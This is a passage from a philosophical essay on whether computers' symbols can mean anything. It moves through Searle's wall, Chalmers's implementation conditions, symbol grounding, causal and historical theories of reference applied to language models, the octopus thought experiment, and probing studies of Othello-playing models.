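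Inputs make the task much harder, because the same state has to lead to different results for different inputs. But Chalmers still finds a loophole. One device might output 0 whatever number it receives, while a second works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. If we give the first device a dial and a memory that records all its inputs, we can define its states so that it also counts as running the second device's program. Chalmers therefore requires a program's states to have separate parts, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape, and a separate part of the physical system to correspond to each. The parts must be able to vary independently and must affect one another as the program says. Walls and rocks don't meet this condition for a complicated program, and very few other objects do.

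Some critics doubt that unused possibilities can matter so much. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a program on a particular run. Chalmers mentions a related worry of Maudlin's. If we block a connection that a machine isn't using, we change what it would have done but not what it does, and it seems odd that this could take away its conscious experience. HalfManHalfWit's lookup table with a bomb attached raised the same difficulty. This is a real problem for anyone who thinks that running a program produces experience, but less of a problem for the claim that a computer runs WordStar and a wall doesn't, since we can type a letter on the computer but not on the wall.

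Searle also granted that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but he thought this wouldn't help, because someone would still have to treat the machine's states as symbols. He denied that a computer has a "program level" separate from its physics. Block argues that such levels are real if they explain things. For example, a round peg one inch across won't go through a square hole that measures one inch from corner to corner, because the sides of the hole are only about 0.7 inches long. This explanation applies to any rigid peg and board, whatever they are made of. Similarly, a program can explain the behaviour of machines that are physically very different. But Block adds that a description can fit something without explaining anything about it, so describing a wall as a word processor wouldn't make it one.

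### Sixteen settings, three readings

Chalmers's requirement excludes the wall but none of the three readings of the box. If the switches had been at 11 and 01, the lamps would have shown 100, which means 3 + 1 = 4 to the first user. The second user would have read the inputs as 3 and 2 and the output as 1, which matches that user's function. The third would have read the inputs as 0 and 2 and the output as 3, which also matches, since 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. Each reading works for the other settings too, because it relabels the complete table of what the box would do, not just one run. Each reading also uses the same separate parts, four switches and three lamps.

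More recent definitions don't remove the ambiguity either. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a system implements a computation if the computation is a simplified version of a translation of the system's causal structure. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout is a very minor translation, so the definition allows it. The definition applies to mathematical models of causes, so we have to model a physical object this way before we can say what it computes.

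HalfManHalfWit compares the box argument with Searle's wall, but the box argument requires only that an ordinary, reliable device fit more than one account of what its symbols mean, not that everything computes everything. We can check that the device fits more than one account.

### What a codebreaker can exclude

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought Searle was wrong to suppose that we can interpret symbols however we like. If we paired the Chinese characters, in dictionary order, with English words in alphabetical order, a Chinese conversation would turn into a jumble that followed no rules anyone could state briefly. Codebreakers depend on wrong interpretations failing in this way. A simple cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but McCarthy said that around twenty letters of text are enough to leave only one that works. The codebreaker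 can then confirm that key by using it to read further messages.

HalfManHalfWit claims that nobody could decipher a dictionary written entirely in an unknown language, but McCarthy gives a reason to doubt this. A long text has a lot of structure, and few subjects will fit it well. Experiments that match the internal codes of separately trained language models test a version of this idea.

His point also qualifies the claim that a bigger box has more possible readings. The claim is true, but the additional readings get harder to state. Suppose that the scanning and printing machine can also multiply, and prints "6" when given "3" and "2". If each numeral *n* names 2ⁿ, it has taken in eight and four and produced sixty-four. On this reading, the machine raises the first number to the base-2 logarithm of the second. The reading still works, but it is no longer as simple as the usual one. If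 the machine could also compare, divide and sort numbers, most of the alternative readings would be extremely clumsy.

It is less clear why the simplest reading should be the correct one. In cryptography, somebody meant something by the message, and the codebreaker already knows English. If a key turns twenty letters of nonsense into good English, that is excellent evidence of what the writer meant, because it is very unlikely to happen by chance. But a supporter of the operations view can't treat simplicity as evidence of what somebody else meant by the symbols. The simplicity of a reading would have to *make* it correct, and that needs a separate argument.

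Simplicity also can't decide between interpretations that are equally simple. The chess program and the war simulation consist of the same instructions, so a codebreaker could study them for years and find no reason to think they were about knights rather than battalions. McCarthy recognized that someone learning a language relies on people's behaviour as well as their words, and that the two together leave essentially one interpretation. This is a strong reply to the claim that any interpretation will do, but it relies on more than the operations a program performs on its symbols.

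### Leaving the numbers out, or bringing the surroundings in

Perhaps we should describe the box without referring to numbers. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has developed a mechanistic account of computation that doesn't require a computer's states to represent anything. For the box, we could just give the table that pairs each setting of the switches with a pattern of lamps. The three users would then be using one computation for three purposes. The reader who thought that the box does only one thing would be right, but that thing would be neither *a* + *b* nor *a* + *b* + 1.

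In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst defends Piccinini's account of computation, which does not appeal to representation. He argues that representation makes computation depend on an observer, so we should stop defining computation by what it represents if we want it to be an objective fact that something computes. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley accepts that an account without representation would be useful, because theories of representation face so many difficulties, but argues that Piccinini's fails.

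Even if we can identify a definite computation in the box by leaving out the meanings, this doesn't save the strongest claim of the operations view, because we can't then get the meanings back from the computation alone. It does help with the weaker claims, because each switch's role in producing the pattern of lamps is a fact about the box that all three users can agree on.

The opposite approach is a semantic account, in which meanings help decide what a system computes. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir defends a semantic account on which laptops and nervous systems compute but stomachs and rocks don't. He takes seriously the problem that one system can implement several automata at once. If implementing the right automaton were enough for a mind, he points out, such a system might have different minds at the same time.

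On an account like this, we could settle what the box computes by looking at its surroundings. If a shopkeeper has wired it to count the customers coming through two doors, then its states represent numbers of customers, and it adds. If the same box sits in a machine that always needs one more than the total, it may compute *a* + *b* + 1. This matches the way we talk about real devices. But the surroundings then supply the meaning, and the operations count as addition only because of that meaning, whereas the operations view needs the meaning to come from the operations.

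### Do brains have the same problem?

We could make the same objection to a brain. Whether a neuron fires depends on the signals it receives, and we could label firing as 1 and silence as 0, or the other way round. When someone adds two and one, the pattern of firing will fit more than one function, just as the pattern of lamps does. Putnam's exchange of objects also works on English sentences, and he used it to raise a question about our own words. So if the ambiguity proves that a computer's symbols have no definite meaning, it seems to prove the same about our thoughts.

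HalfManHalfWit replies in *Downloading Your Consciousness Just Before Death* that people obviously can mean addition, and can see that "1 + 2 = 3" and "I + II = III" say the same thing, so the mind must do more than carry out a computation. *Why Consciousness is not Computation* says that physics describes how things affect one another but not what they are in themselves, and suggests that our brains go beyond computation by using this inner nature of matter to give a structure its content. The proposal is speculative, and it doesn't inherently favour brains over machines, since machines are made of matter too. HalfManHalfWit accepts that a machine could be conscious, but not because of the program it runs.

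One critic in that thread thinks a computation with exactly the same structure as the firing of someone's neurons would need no interpreter. A map needs a key because it leaves out most of the territory, but this computation would duplicate the structure instead of mapping it. HalfManHalfWit replies that the books and the ancestors have exactly the same order, yet are about nothing, or about each other only if someone says so. That is true of books on a shelf, but books don't act on one another as neurons do, so the example doesn't settle whether a working copy of a brain would mean anything.

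The comparison with brains doesn't remove the ambiguity, but it means that nobody can use the ambiguity against computers alone. Anyone who says that our words have definite referents has to explain what fixes them, and then ask whether a machine could have the same thing. Those who agree with Dennett that there is no further fact about what the frog's signal is *really* about can accept some ambiguity in both brains and computers.

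### Does the interpreter have to come first?

HalfManHalfWit draws a more ambitious conclusion from the box, that the mind can't be a computation. The argument is a regress:

1. A physical system computes a particular function only if something interprets it as computing that function.
2. Suppose that interpreting something is itself a computation.
3. Then the interpreter can interpret only if something interprets the interpreter as carrying out that computation.
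4. This continues without end or goes round in a circle, so no interpretation ever gets started.
5. People do interpret things, so interpretation is not, or not only, computation.

Searle made a similar point by asking who reads the symbols in the brain. Some philosophers explain how a computer multiplies six by eight by imagining a clever little person inside it. They then replace that person with several stupider ones who can only add, and continue until only simple switches remain, which need no intelligence. Searle objects that even at the lowest level, someone has to treat the states of the switches as 0s and 1s. The user does this for an ordinary computer, but a brain has no user.

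*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner 2026) gives a recent version of the argument, applied to consciousness. Lerchner calls symbolic computation "a mapmaker-dependent description". On this view, physical processes are continuous, and there are no symbols until a conscious agent divides those processes into a finite set of meaningful states. Computation therefore can't explain how conscious agents come to exist.

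In the message-board debate, one participant objects that the interpretation need not come *before* the computation, because the first premise is only that every computation has an interpretation, and the two could occur together. HalfManHalfWit answers that the point is about dependence, not time. A fire produces heat, and heat can start a fire, but a fire can't produce the very heat that started it. Similarly, if an interpretation is what makes something a computation, that computation can't produce the same interpretation. This is a good answer if the first premise is true in this strong sense.

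That premise is the weakest step. HalfManHalfWit supports it with the box and with a theory of computation. *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015) illustrates the theory with a two-setting switch, which a "representation relation" connects with an abstract binary digit. Something has to supply this relation before we can say that the switch is at 1, or that the box has added two numbers. But the box works without it. If the switches are at 10 and 01, the middle and right-hand lamps light up even if nobody has ever thought of binary numbers, and different settings would have produced different patterns. The three readings show that we need more than the box to call its work addition, but not that the box needs an interpreter to do that work.

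The process of interpreting might be like this too. When someone reads the lamps as "three", one state in their head leads to another, and would have led to a different one if the lamps had been different. The process doesn't need a second reader to watch it, so the regress doesn't start. It would start if the pattern of causes depended on an observer, as Searle's claim about the wall implies, but Chalmers's reply gives good reason to reject that claim.

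*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) considers whether a theory that ties computation to the brain's mechanisms escapes Lerchner's charge. It concludes that the fallacy remains wherever someone takes a computational description to constitute the physical reality rather than usefully describe it. A computationalist can agree that descriptions don't produce thoughts, and say that the mechanism does, because of how its parts affect one another. Searle allowed that we might discover a pattern in his brain with the same structure as a computer program. But he denied that the pattern would be *functioning* as a program without a user, just as a rock shaped like a chair isn't functioning as a chair until someone sits on it. If the pattern is there anyway, the computationalist can claim that it is what matters for thinking, even if they agree not to call it "computation".

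HalfManHalfWit can still rightly ask how such a process could be about the number three rather than whatever number another reading would assign to it. The regress doesn't answer that question. To conclude that no such process could be about anything, we would need Melnyk's premise that relations among a system's own states are never enough for meaning. HalfManHalfWit accepts that the regress would fail if some computations didn't depend on an interpretation, and the box seems to carry out such a computation even when nobody is in the room to read its lamps.

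## What could be missing: contact with the world, or consciousness?

When a shopkeeper wires the four-switch box to two doors, its states come to stand for numbers of customers, although the operations inside the box haven't changed. Many philosophers conclude that symbols refer to things because they are connected to them. Others think no amount of wiring would be enough, because a symbol has a meaning of its own only if someone is conscious of it, or could be.

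### A computer with a camera and arms

According to the robot reply, the Chinese room lacks contact with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen, made or eaten one, or heard people describe one in terms of things we already knew. A computer shut in a room has done none of this. So supporters of the reply suggest putting the computer in a robot with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, and letting it learn as a child does.

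Searle answered by imagining the room inside the robot. In the version quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, some of the symbols the man receives come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out drive the robot's motors. He doesn't know this, so to him the camera's input is just more symbols to look up. Searle added that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes that thinking is not just a matter of handling formal symbols, because the reply adds causal relations with the outside world.

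Searle was right about the concession, but his main answer again depends on what the man knows. A squiggle that arrives whenever a hamburger is in front of the camera could be about hamburgers even if the man doesn't know where it comes from. Fodor objected that a connection through a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind, and that Searle had no reason to infer that every other kind would fail too. But Fodor admitted that we don't know what the right kind is.

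The philosopher Tim Crane thinks that if Searle had gone out and acted among Chinese people, he would soon have realized what the symbols meant. Searle surely would have, but by using his own eyes and his existing understanding of the world. The dispute is about whether a program could do the same.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asks us to imagine learning Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters we look up leads to more strings we have to look up, which Harnad calls a merry-go-round. He thinks the task is difficult but perhaps possible, since codebreakers do something similar with ancient languages. They succeed because they already have a language and experience of the world.

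Harnad thinks we couldn't learn Chinese from the dictionary as our *first* language, even if we also had the whole of Chinese literature. He compares a program that only handles symbols to someone trying to learn this way. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how such a program's symbols could mean something without relying on the meanings in our heads.

Harnad's remedy starts from the senses and has three stages:

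1. When a horse comes into view, the system forms an "iconic representation", a copy of the shape that the horse projects onto its sensors. By laying such copies over one another, it can judge how alike two views are.
2. These copies are too numerous, and blend into one another too smoothly, to show which things are horses. So the system also needs a "categorical representation", which keeps only the features that distinguish horses from things it might confuse with them. A neural network, whose connections change with training, could learn these features from examples and feedback about the right name.
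3. Once the system can pick out horses and stripes, it can combine their names. If it learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognize the first zebra it meets.

Harnad doesn't think a copy of a horse's shape means "horse", any more than the image in a camera does. For him, the symbols have their own meaning only if the system can combine them by rules and can also discriminate, identify and describe the things they stand for. He also denies that we could give a finished program's symbols meaning just by plugging in a camera, because picking out the right objects is most of the problem. If every word in the dictionary were already connected to the world in the right way, he says, we would hardly need the definitions.

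This explains how a word can have a meaning for someone who has never encountered the thing it names, and why a Chinese dictionary is useful to people who already know some Chinese. But a horse painted with stripes would also pass the test for "zebra", just as the plastic model passed the test for "cow". Harnad requires only features that distinguish the members of a category from things they are likely to be confused with, and he accepts that the system may have to revise those features. These revisions don't seem to change what "zebra" refers to, because the painted horse was not a zebra even before anyone learned to tell the difference.

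### One symbol and two birds

Philosophers who explain meaning by causes have paid close attention to mistakes like this. Suppose conservationists put a robot in a New Zealand forest. When its camera detects a kiwi, its program writes K into memory, and K opens a hatch containing food. Occasionally, at dusk, the program also writes K when it detects a weka, another brown flightless bird. If K is about whatever causes it, then K means "kiwi or weka at dusk", and the robot hasn't made a mistake. The table shows how K could be about kiwis alone according to three philosophers' theories.

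| Philosopher | Why K is about kiwis | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry Fodor | Wekas cause K only because kiwis do, and kiwis would still cause K if wekas didn't | Both birds set off the same detector, so each connection may depend on the other |
| Fred Dretske | K indicated kiwis while the robot was learning, and this is why learning gave K control of the hatch | We have to say when the learning ended and errors became possible |
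| Ruth Millikan | The mechanism that responds to K is there because opening the hatch for kiwis worked in the past | A robot with no past would mean nothing by K, even if it worked perfectly |

On Millikan's theory, K could be about kiwis even if most instances of K were false alarms, as long as the successes explain why the mechanism exists. On both her theory and Dretske's, a state's content depends on its history. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of you. Dretske accepted that this "Swampman" would talk as you do but its states would have no content, just as a perfect counterfeit banknote isn't money. He thought most machines were in the same position. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, and that we add by using them. But his theory appears to allow a machine to acquire the right history by learning.

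Does such a history belong to the machine or to the people who built it? The philosopher Vincent Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that a system needs goals to have meaning, because without them nothing counts as using a symbol rightly or wrongly. In 2008 the AI researcher Luc Steels had declared that robots that perceive objects and communicate about them had solved the grounding problem. Müller objects that the programmers had decided what counted as successful communication. Similarly, the conservationists decided that the hatch should open for kiwis.

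But a goal that comes from someone else may not keep depending on them. A trainer chooses what a guide dog learns to stop for, yet the dog stops for the kerb whether or not the trainer is thinking about it. If the robot learned in a similar way, K could be about kiwis even if all the conservationists forgot about the project. K's intentionality would then be independent of their interpretation, though this wouldn't show that the robot understands anything.

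### The brain in a vat

In 1981 Putnam imagined a brain that has always been in a vat, with its neurons connected to a computer that generates a virtual world. The brain's internal processes could match those of someone walking through a forest. But it has never had any contact with trees, and neither has anyone it learned its words from, so Putnam argued that its word "tree" doesn't refer to trees. Its words "brain" and "vat" don't refer to brains or vats either, so it can't wonder whether it is a brain in a vat in the sense that we can.

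Putnam's argument counts against Rapaport's view that a deluded agent doesn't differ in any important way from an agent in a real environment. If Putnam is right, the two agents could have the same internal relations while their words refer to different things.

A word can refer to things its user is no longer in contact with. If someone took your brain out last night and connected it to the computer, your word "tree" would still refer to trees this morning, because of how you learned it. Putnam's argument also doesn't show that the original brain's words are meaningless. Its "and" could work exactly as ours does, and its "tree" might refer to something in the computer that produces its images.

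### Names of people we have never met

Although a program that receives only text seems even more isolated than the brain in the vat, people wrote that text, and people often refer to things they know only from other people's words. In lectures published in 1980, the philosopher Saul Kripke explained this by a chain of communication. Someone names a baby, other people pick up the name and pass it on, and a speaker at the far end of the chain can use it to refer to that person. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever explain that a speaker can talk about zebras because the chain for "zebra" began with zebras, perhaps before the speaker was born. Someone can also refer to Napoleon while being badly wrong about who he was.

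Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, using two cases. In the first, ants crawling through sand happen to leave a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, a logic student called Luke texts you the same sentence. He knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a one-sentence article, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, so the history of the word, rather than his beliefs, must connect it with Peano.

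The text used to train a language model has a history too. People who wrote "Peano" in it were referring to Peano. This history connects the words with things, whether or not the model has access to it. So Mandelkern and Linzen reject the argument that a model can't refer because it receives only the forms of words. They leave open whether a model belongs to our linguistic community in the way that Luke does.

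Watson could have borrowed reference in the same way. It got the string "Robert W. Service" from texts by people writing about the poet. If a word's history is enough, Watson's response referred to him, and the flight program's "Boston" referred to the city because of the people who compiled the table. But a photocopier also passes names on, and nobody thinks it refers to anyone, although a photocopy of Luke's message is about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers, and they address only the first question.

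Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that even the words a language model produces do not refer to anything. Kripke had said that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same person as those they heard it from. If he heard "Napoleon" and gave the name to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it to refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that intentions also decide between the meanings of ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a language model has no such intentions, since it is trained only to predict pieces of text.

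Their examples make a good case that intentions matter, but their reason for denying that models have intentions is weaker. A system trained only to predict text might have to keep track of which kind of bat a story is about, because the words likely to come next depend on it. Mandelkern and Linzen also argue that the intention needed to borrow a name must be very slight, since small children refer to things without any clear idea of reference or of a linguistic community. They don't claim to know whether models have even this slight intention.

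Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe a case in which a speaker doesn't need to choose a meaning. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat and reports it without knowing which kind of bat the original speaker meant, that speaker's intention determines what she reports. A program that repeats a sentence from its texts could be in Sita's position. This is harder to extend to a new sentence that the program composes, because it has no original speaker.

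Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give a different defence of the view that models trained only on text can refer to things in the world. They hold that a representation can connect with the world in the relevant way without sensors or a body, and that adding these wouldn't guarantee the connection. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, summarizes their two conditions for it. The system's internal states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and they must have a history of selection that gives them the function of carrying that information. Text can supply the relations, because events affect what people write. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on people's ratings of a model's answers helps supply the history. If the raters prefer true answers, for example, training may select internal states because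 they carry information about the world. But Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that such a model understands anything.

### What this would concede

If any of these theories is right, the strongest claim of the operations view is false. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water and is called "water", but has a different chemical composition. If we ran the same program on both planets, with the same operations on the same strings, its word "water" would refer to a different liquid on each. The difference comes from the word's history on each planet, and further processing could not replace that history.

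Searle would then be right that formal operations alone are not enough for reference, but it wouldn't follow that a computer's symbols can't mean anything. The philosopher Georges Rey points out that the symbols in a computation can have meanings even though we specify the computation without mentioning them. We can likewise specify a banknote by its size, paper and printing alone, although it also has a value, which depends on things outside it. Fodor accepted that running the same program as a brain isn't enough to have its beliefs, but he remained a computationalist. He thought that thinking consists of operations on symbols, and that the symbols get their content from elsewhere.

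Mandelkern and Linzen end with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that he can refer to Peano, so a history of text seems to be enough contact with the world for Izzy. But Izzy is a conscious human, and those who think meaning needs consciousness will say that the text was enough because he is conscious.

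Müller separates the two issues by adapting Chalmers's distinction between easy and hard problems of consciousness. The easy problem of grounding is to explain and reproduce the behaviour and function of meaning in artificial systems. The hard problem is to explain how physics gives rise to meaning at all, which for Müller includes the *experience* of understanding. He suspects that the hard problem may not be well formed, and recommends working on the easy one. This is reasonable advice for engineers, but reference doesn't fit neatly into either problem. If Dretske is right, only your words refer to anything, even though your Swampman copy behaves the same way and may have the same experiences.

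### Meaning something to someone

Even if K really is about kiwis, we can still ask whether it means anything *to* the robot. In *Harnad responds*, a reply to Searle, Harnad says that there is only one kind of meaning, the kind his thoughts have when he thinks, say, that the cat is on the mat. There is something it is like to think this, and he holds that this subjective quality makes the thought meaningful. Everything else, he says, is meaningful only because a conscious mind can interpret it. He asks whether the states of a robot with grounded symbols might be something in between, and answers that neither logic nor experiment can decide. So Harnad himself doubts that solving the grounding problem would be enough for meaning.

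In an email discussion, Harnad wrote that when he thinks something, "it means something to me", whether or not anyone else can interpret it. Another participant, DB, asked why a system's understanding had to match what its pen pal would expect. A program's symbols might mean something other than what we take them to mean, so the three users of the box could all be wrong about what its symbols mean.

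The distinction between original and derived intentionality expresses Harnad's point more generally. A shopping list is about milk because somebody wrote it and can read it, but that person's wish for milk doesn't need a reader to be about milk. If everything got its intentionality from something else, it seems nothing would have any.

In 1980 Searle wrote mainly about understanding, but by 2010 he was saying that the Chinese room shows that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". He linked the two by arguing that a state with original intentionality must be at least *potentially* conscious. The qualification matters because we aren't conscious of most of our beliefs at any given moment. Someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, and could consciously think it after waking up.

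Searle linked meaning to consciousness by arguing that we always think of things in a particular way. A person can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff, so a causal connection with the stuff can't distinguish the two desires. He thought only a conscious point of view could. But "water" and "H₂O" also play different roles in a person's thinking. Someone who has never studied chemistry will look for a tap if they want water, but may not know what to do if asked for H₂O. A theory that combines causal connections to the outside world with roles inside the system can therefore explain the difference without mentioning consciousness.

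In 2013, the philosopher Terry Horgan made the stronger claim that original intentionality requires internal states with a felt character, and that this felt character is itself about something. On this view, the brain in the vat could have thoughts with original intentionality, because its experiences could be exactly like ours. Putnam could still be right that its word "tree" doesn't refer to trees, as long as its thoughts can be about something else.

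But how a thought feels can't determine everything its words refer to. Putnam observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. For them, thinking "that's an elm" may feel the same as thinking "that's a beech", apart from the sound of the word. Yet if they point to an elm and call it a beech, they have said something false, because their word "beech" refers to beeches. It does so because of how other speakers use it. So even if consciousness is necessary for meaning, we need the world to explain which tree the speaker is talking about.

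### Is any intentionality original?

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy clarifies Dennett's objection that Searle confused having meaning with being conscious of it. A robot produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room" because it is in that room. This causal connection makes the sentence about that robot, even if a listener thinks it is about another one. The listener's interpretation is an additional state, about the sentence, and so would be the robot's awareness of what its sentence meant, if it had any. We also credit toddlers and dogs with limited understanding of language without first deciding what conscious experiences they have.

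Searle can still deny that the robot's sentence has any original intentionality, but he then needs a separate argument for tying meaning to consciousness. The Chinese room can't provide one, since at most it shows that the man is not *aware* of any meaning.

Dennett also denied that anything has original intentionality. In one of his examples, a vending machine built in the United States goes into a certain state when it receives a quarter. If someone moves it to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight also triggers that state, the state comes to mean the Panamanian coin. Going into that state for an American quarter is now a mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought that our own states differ from the machine's only in that they are much more complex and that natural selection, rather than an engineer, designed them. Natural selection has no thoughts,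 so he didn't have to assume any original intentionality at the start of the process.

For Dennett, to say that something has beliefs is to adopt a way of predicting what it will do. A computer has beliefs in this sense if we can predict its behavior successfully by treating it as having them. One objection is that treating a computer as having beliefs is itself a state of mind about the computer. If my state of mind is about the computer only because someone could usefully treat me as having beliefs, we have the same regress as with the interpreter of the box. Dennett can stop the regress by saying that the patterns that make prediction possible are real whether or not anyone uses them. But then intentionality depends on those patterns and not on anyone's interpretation, so it isn't "derived" in the sense that the shopping list's is.

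### What each position costs

Dennett's position is hard to accept because it leaves no further fact about what we mean when two interpretations predict our behaviour equally well. Most people are sure that they mean addition by "plus" and milk by "milk", and he has to say that this certainty goes beyond the facts. But his position lets him judge people and machines by the same standard, without having to explain how either could have a special kind of meaning.

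The historical theories have a different problem. They imply that two machines that work in exactly the same way can differ in whether their symbols mean anything, and that Swampman can discuss the weather without having any thoughts about it. Many philosophers find this unbelievable. However, we could at least investigate the difference by finding out whether the robot learned to detect kiwis or was assembled by chance by lightning.

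If meaning requires consciousness, it isn't clear how we could investigate meaning. Suppose someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answer "12", but you experience hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. On a view like Horgan's, you seem to have misunderstood, although your answer was correct and nobody could have noticed. Philosophers also imagine "zombies", which behave exactly as people do but have no experiences. If zombies are possible, they would speak perfect English without understanding it, and we couldn't tell them from people who understand it.

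Searle agreed that we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, but he thought we should withdraw the attribution once we learned that it was only running a program. When critics asked how he knew that other people understood anything, he replied that the issue was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He was right that these are separate questions. But if no behaviour could ever count for or against "real" understanding, then it makes no difference to anything we use language for, and natural selection couldn't have favoured creatures that had it.

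Harnad accepts that no test can guarantee that something has a mind, but he argues from evolution that we shouldn't worry too much about zombies. If mindless creatures could have done everything we do, natural selection would not have favored us over them, since evolution "can't read minds" any better than we can. He therefore thinks it more likely that a robot able to do everything a person can, among real objects as well as in conversation, would have a mind too. This is a guess about which systems are conscious, and a robot that passed the test would not confirm it.

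## What have models trained on text shown about form and meaning?

IBM's engineers wrote much of Watson's knowledge of English into rules. A language model gets no such rules and learns from the form of text, so it is a better test of how much meaning form can supply. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. A network then adjusts each vector to fit the words around it. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives the example of "play", which ends up with one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". The network uses these vectors to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. If the training text continues "the cat sat on the" with "mat", training changes the network's settings slightly to make "mat" more probable there. The model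 writes by picking a probable next token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that this kind of training can't produce meaning. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

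Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, and the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A's messages contained similar words. Finally, A writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has no idea what she means and can't help.

Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate, which are about things outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they concluded that no learner could recover the relation from any amount of text alone. They also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test of its behaviour.

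In December 2019 they tried two such tests on GPT-2. Its advice about the bear was useless, and none of its five attempts to continue "Three plus five equals" gave eight. They thought this sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. GPT-3 proved them wrong within months. OpenAI, which described the model in 2020, had trained it only to predict text, and it could add two-digit numbers almost without error after being shown a few examples.

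Models of 2026 do such sums routinely and can give sensible advice about bears. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that reason, write and run code, and look things up on the web. But many current models have also learned from images, people's ratings or the results of their own actions. Bender and Koller had allowed that a system might learn meaning from such additional information, so GPT-3's sums, though less impressive, are better evidence about what a model can learn from form alone.

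The claim about meaning is harder to test, because Bender and Koller could accept almost any success by a model without giving up the claim. They discussed programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ones trained on translated sentences, it would follow, perhaps surprisingly, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who answers every success this way can't be proved wrong by how well a model performs, and so can't use a model's failures as evidence either.

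They argued that the octopus would eventually fail because people keep having new things to say, and it would have to memorize infinitely many messages and replies. This argument assumes that the octopus works like a lookup table, and researchers can check whether a real model does.

### A board inside the network

One well-known test used the board game Othello, in which a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on about 20 million lists of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top predicted move was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions.

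The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe got about 1.7 percent of the squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26 percent wrong when trained on a model with random settings, so most of the information came from what the first model had learned. The researchers also altered the vectors to change the colour of a disc on this internal board. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered position, even when the position could not arise in a legal game and so would be missing from a table of memorized games.

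In a similar experiment, first reported in 2023, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a model on programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text preceded each program with a few examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but never showed the steps in between. As training went on, a probe became better at recovering those steps from the model's vectors.

A probe might do this by learning to run the commands itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant, for instance by treating "turn left" as "turn right", and worked out the steps that would follow. A new probe was worse at finding these steps in the same vectors. If the probes had simply learned to run the commands themselves, the change should have made little difference.

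Bender and Koller had accepted that a learner could get some meaning from examples of inputs and outputs in program text, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret those examples. Jin and Rinard's model was not equipped in this way, so their result counts against this condition.

Both experiments are about roles within a system. An Othello disc's role may be all the meaning it has, as with a knight in chess. But nothing in the vectors connects the model's internal board with a particular board on somebody's table, or the grid with a real robot's floor.

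### What a learner can get from assertions

Programmers often write tests such as "assert 2+2 == 4" to state that two expressions should have the same value. Ordinary sentences can do this too, as in "This cat is the cat that Mary owns." Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much meaning a learner could get from such assertions in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their imaginary learner gets more help than any real text would give, because it can choose any two expressions and any context and ask whether the expressions have the same value there.

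The learner has to give each expression a representation. It succeeds if another procedure, which can't make queries, can always determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

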